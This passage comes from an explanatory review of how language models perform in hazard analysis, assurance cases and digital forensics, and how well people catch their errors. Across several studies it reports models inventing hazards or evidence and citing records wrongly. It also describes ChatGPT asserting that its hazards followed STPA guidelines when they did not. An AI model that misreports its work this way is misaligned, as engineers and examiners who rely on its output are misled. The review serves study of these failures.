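| It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The command comes half a second late, and the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow |
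| It stops the command too soon or applies it for too long | The pedestrian drops out of the camera's view and the brakes release while the car is still moving |

Each entry leads to a safety constraint, for instance that the controller must hold the brakes until the car has stopped or the driver takes over. The four questions make the search systematic, but only for commands in the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the driver, nobody asks the questions about the driver, who may be able to cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator.

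### Safety arguments and their defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an automatic emergency brake, for example, the main claim might be that it prevents collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 50 km/h. Smaller claims about detecting people, reacting in time and stopping support it, and each rests on test results or analyses. An assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*).

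A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. One example is a report that the car hit a clearly visible pedestrian at 30 km/h. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if all the braking tests took place on dry roads in daylight, they are poor evidence that the brake works in rain at night, even if it does.

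### The NASA review

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, looked for scientific support for using models in this way. The two NASA researchers found 14 works. Seven proposed generating arguments, six proposed finding defeaters and four proposed translating arguments into formal logic, with some overlap. Only eight described a study of whether the idea works. These studies used three designs, sometimes in combination:

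- Knowledge checks, in four works, quiz a model about assurance cases. One asked 13 questions of fact, such as how many kinds of element a notation has, and six that required the model to produce a small example.
- Replication checks, in six works, test whether a model can reproduce what people have already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors found that it had completely identified more than half of the known defeaters.
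- Comparisons between models or prompts measure which comes closest to a human original.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of this evidence demonstrates efficacy. The quiz answers are in manuals available online, and a model can know the notation without being able to argue soundly. The replication checks used examples from papers published before the models' training cutoffs, so a model may have repeated answers from its training data. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what standards such as DO-178C require. Comparing models can identify the best one without showing that it is good enough.

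Scoring a model against a human original also gives it no credit for finding a real flaw that the original authors overlooked.

Graydon and Lehman also ask what a model should be compared with, since an engineer with a checklist of common defeaters might do just as well. They doubt that models will save much money, because the expensive part of a safety argument is the thinking.

Their criticism of the studies is convincing. Their general view that models reproduce patterns without understanding principles has held up less well, since models have now solved open problems with machine-checked proofs. But a proof checker rejects every invalid step, and no comparable checker exists for a safety argument written in prose.

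### Three later studies

Later work has not overturned the NASA judgement. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into prompts and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems but invented others, and some of their comments were too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still needed. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, none of which measures how many flaws a review missed.

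Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared 217 assurance cases generated by GPT-4o with seven human originals. The generated cases contained counterparts for 99% of the human-written elements in one collection and 75% in the other. The links between elements matched much less well, with the collections scoring 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and false links. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the model captures content more reliably than structure. Poor structure would be a serious weakness, because a test result attached to the wrong claim does not support it.

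Both halves of that conclusion are doubtful. The generated cases originally had no links, so the researchers had GPT-4o add them using a prompt they wrote themselves. The content score pairs each human element with a generated one, but the published formula sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so a model could score well just by writing enough elements. In the collection that scored 99%, the generated cases averaged 16 elements and the originals 11.5. In the other collection, which scored 75%, the generated cases averaged 17 elements and the originals 24, and those lengths alone would produce a score of about 71%.

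*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents the most elaborate of the three, a tool for STPA. The model proposes the controllers and their commands. For each command, the tool then creates a blank entry for each of the four types of unsafe action, and the model must fill it in or explain why that type doesn't apply. The model therefore can't skip a type, although it can still overlook a controller.

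The researchers also applied the tool to itself, since a faulty analysis tool can contribute to an accident. From this they derived eight rules, such as logging every request to the model and recording which version answered. They then had other models analyse the tool, with the rules included in the models' instructions. The analyses by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together touched on all eight rules, while those by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini touched on three. Without such instructions, the two GPT models averaged 4.7 rules over three runs, more than they touched on with them. In an earlier experiment, coverage had appeared to jump with the fullest instructions, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. No safety engineers have independently scored the tool's analyses, so the study cannot show how many real hazards the tool finds.

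### Missed hazards and false additions

Most studies that directly compare models with people are small. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024), a co-author of the STPA handbook, gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked it to list the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a temperature control fault, although the handbook defines a hazard as a state of the whole system. Its answer nevertheless stated that the hazards followed the guidelines. After two hours and 22 rounds of correction, the list contained two hazards. Human practitioners had found three, including the exposure of people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions.

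Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA would need 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part and 10 to 20 minutes to do it, with one to three rounds of expert review. The study covered one conversation with a 2024 model and simple prompts, so the timings are weak evidence about current models. Most of the wrong results would have looked reasonable to someone without training in STPA, and this concern is likely to remain relevant for longer.

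In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not use systems thinking when they worked alone, and did not build on their earlier answers.

False additions are easier to count. In a Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a plant and ask what would happen if, for example, the flow in a pipe were too high, too low or reversed. Siddique cites an evaluation in which only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios produced by four leading models were valid.

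Asking a model again may not recover the items it missed. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports that as the researchers added queries on an STPA hazard-analysis task, recall (the share of correct items found) levelled off at around 92%, while precision (the share of listed items that were correct) kept falling. If there were 50 unsafe actions to find, about four would stay missing while the list of false ones grew. A separate validation step removed some of the false items.

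A draft chapter of a nuclear safety document also contained both omissions and additions. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Idaho National Laboratory in which a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o drafted the chapter from engineering documents. The reactor was hypothetical, but the test facility that would house it is real. The tool gave the design limit for leaks from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second instead of 5,500, so a building leaking at 8,000 would wrongly pass. The draft also described emergency cooling systems that the reactor does not have and left out some important facts about the facility.

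Newer models did better on one section that the researchers used for comparison. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct leak limit, and Claude received full marks on all four criteria. But GPT-5.2 did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. A reader could check every number in its section against the source documents and still miss this omission.

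The laboratory's safety analysts estimated that the GPT-4o draft would save about half the time needed to write the document, but they did not measure the saving. Field studies are needed to determine how well engineers find errors in such drafts in practice.

### Variation between models and between runs

Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o produced 45. The counts varied far less between repeated runs of the same model. For the four models they reran, the standard deviation was at most 12% of the average in 11 of 12 cases. However, runs with similar counts may not list the same unsafe control actions, and a longer list is not necessarily a better analysis.

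Comparing two lists is difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models because they had given the same controllers different names. Its replacement, which matches entries by shared words, still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than a method that compares meanings. When two models appear to disagree, engineers should therefore check whether they have only worded the same hazard differently.

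Consistent answers can also mislead. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested Idaho National Laboratory's own assistant, which is based on GPT-4o, with reworded questions. Asked three times for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in reactors, it answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but at about 1,090°C the stiffness is 125.5 gigapascals. None of the answers mentioned temperature, although the assistant named it immediately when asked what mattered most in determining the value.

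They also asked three times how stress affects the time control-room operators take to act. All three answers said that stress slows operators down, but some kinds of acute stress make them faster and more prone to error. An engineer who relied on the agreement between the answers would have missed this, which could matter a great deal in a hazard analysis.

When a tool searches a company's documents, its settings also affect the output. Sinha Roy and colleagues varied how their tool divided the source documents into passages. When neighbouring passages did not overlap, the draft covered the reactor building well but did not reliably cover the cooling systems. The researchers describe the output as neither reproducible nor predictable, so a safety team that wants to explain an omission later would need to keep the prompts, settings and source documents as well as the draft.

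### Prompting the analyst or ending the search

Even an unreliable list can be useful if it makes an engineer think of something new. Siddique cites research in which 64% of a model's responses about hazards contained useful information. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that step-by-step help from a model could let developers without safety training carry out hazard analysis, so that experts could cover more projects, but they also warn of over-reliance. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a single request to list hazards is a poor way to get such help because the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace.

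Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the claims in a report on Hardens, a project on safety software for nuclear plants. The two lists shared many items, but each also had some of its own. Bloomfield used the overlap to estimate how many defeaters both had missed, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many of them turn up in the next catch. The estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the number of shared items. Two lists of 20 with 10 items in common would suggest 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40 defeaters. Together the lists contain 30 distinct defeaters, so about 10 would be missing.

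The method assumes that the lists are independent. If similar training leads both models to list the same 16 items, the estimate falls to 25, of which the lists contain 24, and the search looks almost finished. Bloomfield recognises this problem and treats the real estimates as speculative. Neither model named the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they identified its general class. Bloomfield found the exchange helpful for understanding the system but somewhat addictive, and warns that it can displace actual thinking.

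Siddique develops this objection into a theory of four ways a model's list can reduce the number of other hazards engineers find. The list suggests what kinds of hazard to look for. Engineers spend most of their time checking it, and they doubt their own ideas when the list doesn't include them. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes also allow less time. These effects multiply. Suppose the list's framing leaves 80% of an engineer's usual ability to find other hazards, checking leaves 35% of the time for an independent search, self-doubt removes a fifth of the new findings, and a shorter schedule removes a tenth of the rest. The engineer would then find about 20% as many hazards outside the list as before (0.8 × 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.9).

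Of these figures, only the 35% is based on Siddique's paper, which estimates, but did not measure, that 30% to 40% of the effort remains for independent search. The theory favours having people and the model work separately and then merging their lists, partly because it assumes that people are unaffected by a list they haven't seen. That assumption is plausible, but it does not show how much harm seeing the list does.

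Expert feedback can also make a model look better than it is. If the expert has to know the answer already, the model has not helped to find it. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) found that ChatGPT's risk analyses of machinery fully agreed with expert analyses only after rounds of expert feedback. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

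An experiment could test whether a model's list of hazards helps engineers think of new ones or leads them to stop searching early. Researchers would randomly assign safety engineers to work without a model, to receive its list at the start, or to receive it only after finishing their own. All groups would have the same total time. The systems analyzed would have to be new, so that no published analysis of them could be in the model's training data, and an independent panel would prepare the reference list of hazards.

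The total number of hazards found would not settle the question. Suppose the panel knows of 40 hazards and the model lists 24 of them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Way of working | Found among the model's 24 | Found among the 16 it missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| List first, if it ends the search early | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| List first, if it prompts new ideas | 24 | 11 | 35 |
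| Engineers first, then the list | 24 | 8 | 32 |

Engineers who start with the model's list of hazards can end up with more hazards in total than engineers working alone, even if the list narrows their search. A study that counted only totals would therefore report a success either way. If the engineers with the list find fewer of the hazards that the model missed than engineers working alone do, the list has narrowed their search.

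The researchers should use several lists for each system, because lists vary between models and between runs, and they should also count false additions. Another group could work from an ordinary checklist, the alternative that Graydon and Lehman propose. The researchers could also delete one serious hazard from some copies of the model's list, then test whether engineers given those copies find it more or less often than engineers working alone.

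## Experiments with models that examine digital evidence

Researchers have no complete list of hazards to check a hazard analysis against, but they can create a list of correct answers for digital evidence by putting known messages on a phone or known files on a disk. They then count what a model finds, misses and makes up. The value of the resulting score depends largely on how complete the list is.

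### From the copy to the report

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Improving Digital Forensic Investigation* (2024) divides a digital examination into collection, preservation, examination or analysis, and reporting. For the phone seized after the stabbing, the work comes down to about six steps:

| Step | What a model may do | How it can err |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | Very little, apart from writing a script to run the copying tool | The script skips a folder or changes something on the phone |
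| Extract messages, calls and files | Write code to decode an unfamiliar database, or clean up damaged text | Deleted rows go missing, or a "repaired" phone number differs from the stored one |
| Search | Write a search script, or pick out the messages that matter | It overlooks slang, or flags a joke |
| Build a timeline | Convert times and put the events in order | It mixes time zones |
| Interpret | Suggest what the events mean | It presents a suspicion as a finding |
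| Report | Draft the findings with references | It adds a statement that no record supports, or cites the wrong record |

A time-zone error can reverse the order of events. One database row in Khatiwala, Addai and Xu's *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) contains the timestamp 1617477858090, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. This timestamp corresponds to 19:24:18 on 3 April 2021 in Universal Time and 15:24:18 in US Eastern time. If a model leaves a message in Universal Time but converts the reply to Eastern time, the reply can seem to come hours before the message. Ordinary software does this conversion the same way every time, so there is little reason to use a model for it.

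A summary of the phone can contain three faults that need separate counts:

- A missed item. The summary leaves out a message in which the owner agrees to meet the victim.
- An invented item. It states that the owner bought a knife, but no message mentions one.
- A true statement tied to the wrong source. It correctly states that the owner planned to be at the station at nine, but cites a message from someone else's conversation.

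An examiner can catch the knife the model invented and the wrong citation by comparing the summary with the records it cites. Finding the message the model missed takes a separate search, because the summary does not cite it.

### Scripts that search a disk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests forensic software on disks with known contents. *AutoDFBench* (Wickramasekara, Densmore and colleagues, 2025) applied NIST's text-search tests to scripts written by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scripts had to find particular text in ordinary files, in deleted files and, on the Windows disk, in space that no file currently used. For each of the 121 tests, each model wrote scripts in two programming languages, from both a short and a detailed prompt, and repeated each combination ten times, which made 24,200 runs in all.

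The score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, if a disk holds 80 relevant items and a script returns 50, of which 40 are correct, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. A perfect script has an F1 of 1. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o's average F1 was 0.043 and Claude's was 0.036. With the short prompt, the averages were 0.006 and 0.005. GPT-4o's scripts were perfect in 11 of 4,840 runs.

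When the researchers kept only the best of the ten runs for each test, both models' scores with the detailed prompt rose to about 0.4, so the models did sometimes write a useful script. But an examiner with a real disk doesn't know the right answers, and so can't tell which of ten scripts to trust.

*DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from the same NIST material. Nine models each wrote about 500 search scripts. The most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got five right, and another 309 of its scripts failed to run because of syntax errors. Some models' scripts used files, commands or libraries that did not exist. Other scripts found the right text but left out a comma or a prefix in the output, which the benchmark marked as wrong, so the scores partly measure how well the models followed a strict format.

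All of these models are now old, and neither benchmark allowed them to run a script, read the error message and try again. Coding agents do this routinely, and it would probably prevent most of the crashes. It would not help with a script that runs without an error but misses the deleted files. Finding that mistake would require testing the script on a disk with known contents.

*AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) later extended such tests beyond searching to recovering deleted files, reconstructing files from fragments, and examining the Windows registry and SQLite databases, where many phone apps keep their messages. The benchmark now has 63 test cases and 10,968 scenarios. One SQLite test checks whether a tool reports deleted and updated rows, and another checks whether it names the source file of every item. The benchmark also accepts results from conventional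 forensic tools, which would allow a direct comparison with generated scripts.

### Knowledge of forensics and skill at it

*DFIR-Metric* also shows that models can be much better at answering questions about forensics than at doing the work. On 700 multiple-choice questions, drawn partly from professional certification material, GPT-4o averaged 93% and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same. The benchmark also includes 50 practical problems, such as analysing a log or decoding a hidden message, each in three versions. GPT-4.1 did best, but it solved all three versions of only 28% of the problems. The models could not run code in this part, which is a serious handicap when decoding a block of numbers.

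Cherif and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, none for a skipped question and minus two for a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 got 47 right and 103 wrong, scoring −159. GPT-4o got 46 right and 86 wrong but skipped 18, scoring −126. Counting only right answers would put GPT-4.1 first. The penalty seems to suit forensic work better, because an examiner can follow up an unanswered question but may never notice a confident wrong answer.

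A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also gave overly firm answers to uncertain questions. In *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it – now walk me through it!*, Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 60 times on four tasks. The model is small enough for a laboratory to run on its own computers, and all of its reasoning is visible. Two runs hit the length limit, which left 58 to assess.

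The model always answered correctly when deciding whether a chat was relevant to an investigation and when looking for an attack in a list of typed commands. But each task used only one set of evidence, so 15 correct answers about one chat are not independent successes.

It did much worse on a timeline from a suspected data theft. The timeline showed that someone had connected a USB drive, but not that anyone had copied the file. The prompt required a yes or no, and the model's answer supported the suspicion every time. The assessors found its justification satisfactory in only 3 of 14 runs. Its reasoning often described the evidence as inconclusive, but its answer left this out.

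The prompt was partly to blame because it offered no way to say "the timeline does not show this". But investigators also ask yes-or-no questions, usually with a suspicion already in mind. The visible reasoning was useful here because it revealed the doubt. It is less useful for judging whether an answer is right, since Michelet and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of the reasoning and the quality of the answer.

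The model was weakest at planning an examination. It often recommended a write blocker, which is not practical for a smartphone, and it confused the names and purposes of well-known forensic tools.

### Word overlap and factual accuracy

*Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the lack of standard evaluation a critical gap. In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline analysis* (2025), Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon proposed a quantitative method inspired by NIST's programme, along with a dataset with known answers.

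Known answers are useful only if the scoring method distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. BLEU and ROUGE, two common scores for generated text, count the words or short runs of words that the text shares with a reference. BLEU mainly measures how much of the generated text appears in the reference, and ROUGE is often used to measure how much of the reference appears in the generated text.

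Suppose the reference is "The owner did not meet Dan at nine" and a model writes "The owner did meet Dan at nine". All seven of the model's words are among the reference's eight, so its sentence scores very well on single words. Another model writes "No meeting with Dan took place at nine". Only three of its eight words match exactly, so the false sentence gets a far higher score than the true one.

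A wrong date or phone number may also change only one word in a long summary. Neither score checks whether a citation leads to the right record. A better method is to split the report into separate factual claims and compare each one with the evidence, but this takes much more work.

### Forty correct items out of 42

A score based on facts can also mislead, depending on which facts it counts. Khatiwala and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a 13-gigabyte copy of a Samsung Galaxy Note 10 containing 61 apps and 2,864 databases. The copy came from competitions held by Cellebrite, a maker of phone-extraction tools, with a story about a suspected car thief. The researchers converted the databases to text and asked GPT-4 to extract items such as names, email addresses, times and search queries. They report over 95% accuracy.

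The evaluation covered 2,000 database rows, which is much less than 13 gigabytes. GPT-4 returned 42 items from these rows, and 40 were correct, giving a precision of 95.24%. The paper reports this same figure as extraction accuracy, precision and artifact integrity.

It also reports a recall of 100%, but only because it assumes that GPT-4 missed nothing. If the 2,000 rows contained 80 relevant items, recall would be 50% and the reported accuracy would still be 95%.

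The oracle consisted of Cellebrite's competition solutions and the judgment of forensic experts. The solutions cover only the questions the organisers chose to ask, so they can confirm that a returned item is right but do not list everything relevant on the phone. To measure recall, someone would have had to go through all 2,000 rows and list the relevant items before seeing the model's output.

A sample of 42 items is small even for measuring precision. With two errors in 42, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 84%, and that calculation treats the items as independent although they came from one phone.

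Instructing GPT-4 to correct inconsistencies in the data carries its own risk. In one of the paper's examples, an email address begins "heisenbergercarro" in the database row but "heisenbergcarro" in the model's output. This may be a typing error in the paper, but a model that corrects inconsistencies in evidence could make the same change, and the altered address might belong to someone else.

The system's best feature is that each item keeps an identifier pointing to its database, table and row, so an examiner can open the original. The researchers then linked the items to one another, for instance an email address to an app, and 68 of the 72 links were correct. In one of the other four, the system tied a genuine email address to the suspect's Twitter activity although no log supported the connection, even though the identifier led to the right row.

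Wickramasekara and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo found 91.7% of the evidence items in data from mobile devices, missing about one in twelve.

### Fifty messages among 100,000

Precision from one test may not carry over to a real phone, where relevant messages are often rare. Suppose a phone holds 100,000 messages, of which 50 matter to the case. A model finds 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

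| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 1,000 | about 1,045 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 98,950 | about 98,955 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of the flagged messages are relevant, even though the model classifies 99% of all the messages correctly. A program that flagged nothing would classify 99.95% correctly. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about 100 false hits alongside the 45 true ones.

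The model could still be very useful as a filter. An examiner would read about 1,000 messages instead of 100,000 and could discard the false hits. The danger is that someone treats the flags as findings or writes a summary from them without reading the messages.

The five missed messages are a harder problem because they are among almost 99,000 that nobody plans to read. If the examiner checks a random 1,000 of these, the chance of finding any of the five is only about 5%. If the sample contains nothing relevant, the examiner can conclude by the 3/*n* rule only that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged messages are relevant, which could still be almost 300. A keyword search for the victim's name or the meeting place may be a better use of the examiner's time.

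*Digital Forensics Round-Up, July 09 2025*, from the trade site Forensic Focus, describes a study that tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 on over 140,000 messages that Korean police supplied from real drug cases. According to this summary, the models could effectively distinguish genuine criminal messages from metaphorical language. The site's *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 17 2025* describes what appears to be the same study and lists precision, recall, F1 and hallucination rates among its measures.

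Neither summary gives the figures, so "effectively" could mean ten false hits on a phone or a thousand. Real messages are valuable for testing because they contain slang that researchers might not think to invent. But nobody planted them with a known meaning, so people have to decide what each one meant and may get some wrong.

### Checking claims against their sources

The most detailed check of complete reports is Das, Ahmed and colleagues' *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (October 2026). The researchers had three models each write one report on each of two phones, and prompted them to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, and note when it was insufficient. They then split the six reports into 612 claims and compared each claim with the evidence.

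The models received 2,192 records for the first phone, a public test dataset. The researchers later defined 27 facts that the reports should have included and used them to check for omissions.

| Model | Claims | Claims not fully supported | Valid citations | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 203 | 47 | 168 of 189 | 27 of 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 57 | 0 of 135 | 27 of 27 |
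| Qwen3-235B | 202 | 27 | 145 of 189 | 27 of 27 |

All three models would have received full marks on a test that counted only missed facts, but 131 of their 547 claims, almost a quarter, went beyond the evidence or conflicted with it. Only three directly contradicted the evidence. The records neither confirmed nor contradicted most of the faulty claims, so a reader is less likely to notice them than direct contradictions.

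Llama's score of zero for citations doesn't show how serious its errors were. Das and colleagues point out that a citation can fail because it names a record that isn't in the evidence or because it gives a real record's identifier in the wrong form, but they don't report how many failures were of each kind. Citing a nonexistent record is much more serious than misformatting an identifier, which an examiner could correct.

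The researchers used the second phone, an old LG belonging to one of them, to test whether the models could report that there were no findings. The models received 65 records, mostly technical, none of which justified a forensic finding under the study's rules. They still made 65 claims. Seventeen had no factual content to assess. Of the other 48, the researchers judged 38 unsupported, eight supported, one contradicted and one overstated.

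A file or timestamp on a phone doesn't show who used the phone or why, but the models often drew such conclusions from these records. The case was a deliberate stress test, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often models err on ordinary phones. It does reveal a limitation of tests that include only phones with something to find, which cannot show how a model handles an innocent person's phone.

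The study is small, with one report per model and phone, and two of the three models were among the smaller or cheaper ones on the market. The researchers also assessed the claims themselves. Even trained people often disagree about whether a record supports a sentence, and the researchers' first and second assessments agreed on 494 of the 612 claims (81%), so they had to resolve the rest.

Checking at this level of detail is also slow. The study did not time it, but at two minutes per claim, checking Gemini's 203 claims about the first phone would take almost seven hours.

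### Right answers without evidence

A claim can be true even if the evidence an examiner holds doesn't support it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (October 2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested this with logs from AI agents that handled payments at a simulated bank. Before each action, an agent listed the inputs it was relying on, using short labels such as "in-3". A separate table matched each label to a record.

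The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 which record the agent had cited in each of 64 cases. Withholding the table made 28 of the cases impossible to answer from the evidence, and the right response was to say so. Sonnet did so in two cases and named a record in the other 26, of which 22 matched the full log. Luna declined to answer seven times and made 21 unsupported claims, 12 of which were correct.

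Sonnet would have scored 22 out of 28 if researchers had compared its answers only with the truth, but it scored 2 when they judged the answers by what the evidence supported. The same could happen with the seized phone. Suppose a message says "bring it tonight", and the phone identifies the sender only as contact 3 because someone has deleted the contact list. A model may name Dan, who sent many of the other messages, and it may be right, but the examiner couldn't show a court where the name came from.

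Asking a second model would not have solved the problem, because in 11 of the 64 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer.

When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, so they may do better with it on. But a simple program that matched the text and looked up the labels handled all 64 cases correctly, with and without the table. Where ordinary software can check a link between records, there is little reason to rely on a model's reading of it. The evidence may also contain text that misleads a model.

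Additional training can improve a model's citations. ForensicLLM is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained on questions and answers from forensic research articles and on digital artifacts. According to Das and colleagues, this training improved its answers and source attribution, but citation errors remained a concern. It is also easier to train a model to answer forensic science questions with references than to examine a phone, because the phone's records are not in any model's training data.

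### Authorship and causes of death

There are fewer figures for other forensic disciplines. In authorship analysis, an examiner compares the style of a disputed text with texts by known writers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews other researchers' experiments. In one of them, a method based on Llama 3 70B picked the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

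The texts were film reviews and blog posts, and the author was one of the ten candidates. In a real case, the person who wrote a threatening letter may not be among the suspects. Suppose the writer is on the list in only 60% of cases, and a method that always picks someone is right 85% of the time when the writer is listed. It will then be right in about half of all cases (0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51). In the 40% of cases where the writer isn't listed, it will always pick an innocent person.

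In another experiment that Mikros cites, models judged whether the same person had written two pieces of program code. Their answers had a correlation of 0.78 with the truth, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If half the pairs had the same author and both kinds of error were equally common, the models would have been wrong about roughly 11% of pairs. With hundreds of possible authors, they chose the right one about two-thirds of the time. The language of a text also affects accuracy. In a comparison of older statistical methods, accuracy was significantly higher for English texts than for Greek ones, even though the same people had written both on the same topics.

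*Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death analysis?* tested five models and found that all produced some false statements. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described grazes on a dead person's thighs, knees and left elbow as scald burns from long immersion in hot water. Under the microscope, the skin showed none of the collagen damage that a scald causes. The injuries were real, so a check that only confirmed their presence in the records would have missed the false explanation.

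## Field studies of engineers checking generated work

Most proposals for using language models in safety-critical work depend on a person checking the output. Yu and colleagues concluded that assurance cases still needed human reviewers, and Wei and colleagues leave FORGE's results for an assurance engineer to check. The protection this gives depends on how many errors the reviewers find. Graydon and Lehman expressed doubts about such supervision in their NASA review, and several experiments have now measured parts of it.

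The main worry is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an examiner copies an invented knife purchase from a model's summary into a report. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something the system didn't flag, such as a message the summary left out. Both occurred with older automation in aviation, so better language models may not remove the problem.

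### Faults that pass the first check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent fault that passed those checks in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

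One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants corrected the silent fault in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). The researchers traced where the other attempts went wrong:

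| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so an instruction to check the code would probably have changed little. The hard part was thinking of a test that the faulty code would fail. Participants' confidence that the code met every requirement was no guide either, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on successful attempts and 5.8 on unsuccessful ones, but some of that difference must be time spent fixing a fault after finding it.

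Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it will matter more as models improve, because reviewers will see longer runs of correct code between faults.

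The 39% detection rate is specific to this experiment's tasks and participants. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and from 17% among self-rated beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. Engineers who review brake software for a living would probably do better, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

### Reading a postcondition

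Supporters of machine-checked proof suggest that people review a short specification instead of the code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people do this by asking 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge model-written postconditions for a series of functions. The participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

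One function returned the items that two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect postcondition required the result to keep duplicates from the first list. For the lists (1, 1, 2) and (1, 4), the right answer is (1), but the postcondition required (1, 1). Only 10% of the participants who judged this postcondition noticed that it was wrong.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 postconditions and 100 are wrong. At these rates, the reviewers would accept 51 of the wrong ones and about 665 of the right ones. About 7% of the accepted postconditions would be wrong, down from 10% before review. The reviewers would also reject about 235 correct ones.

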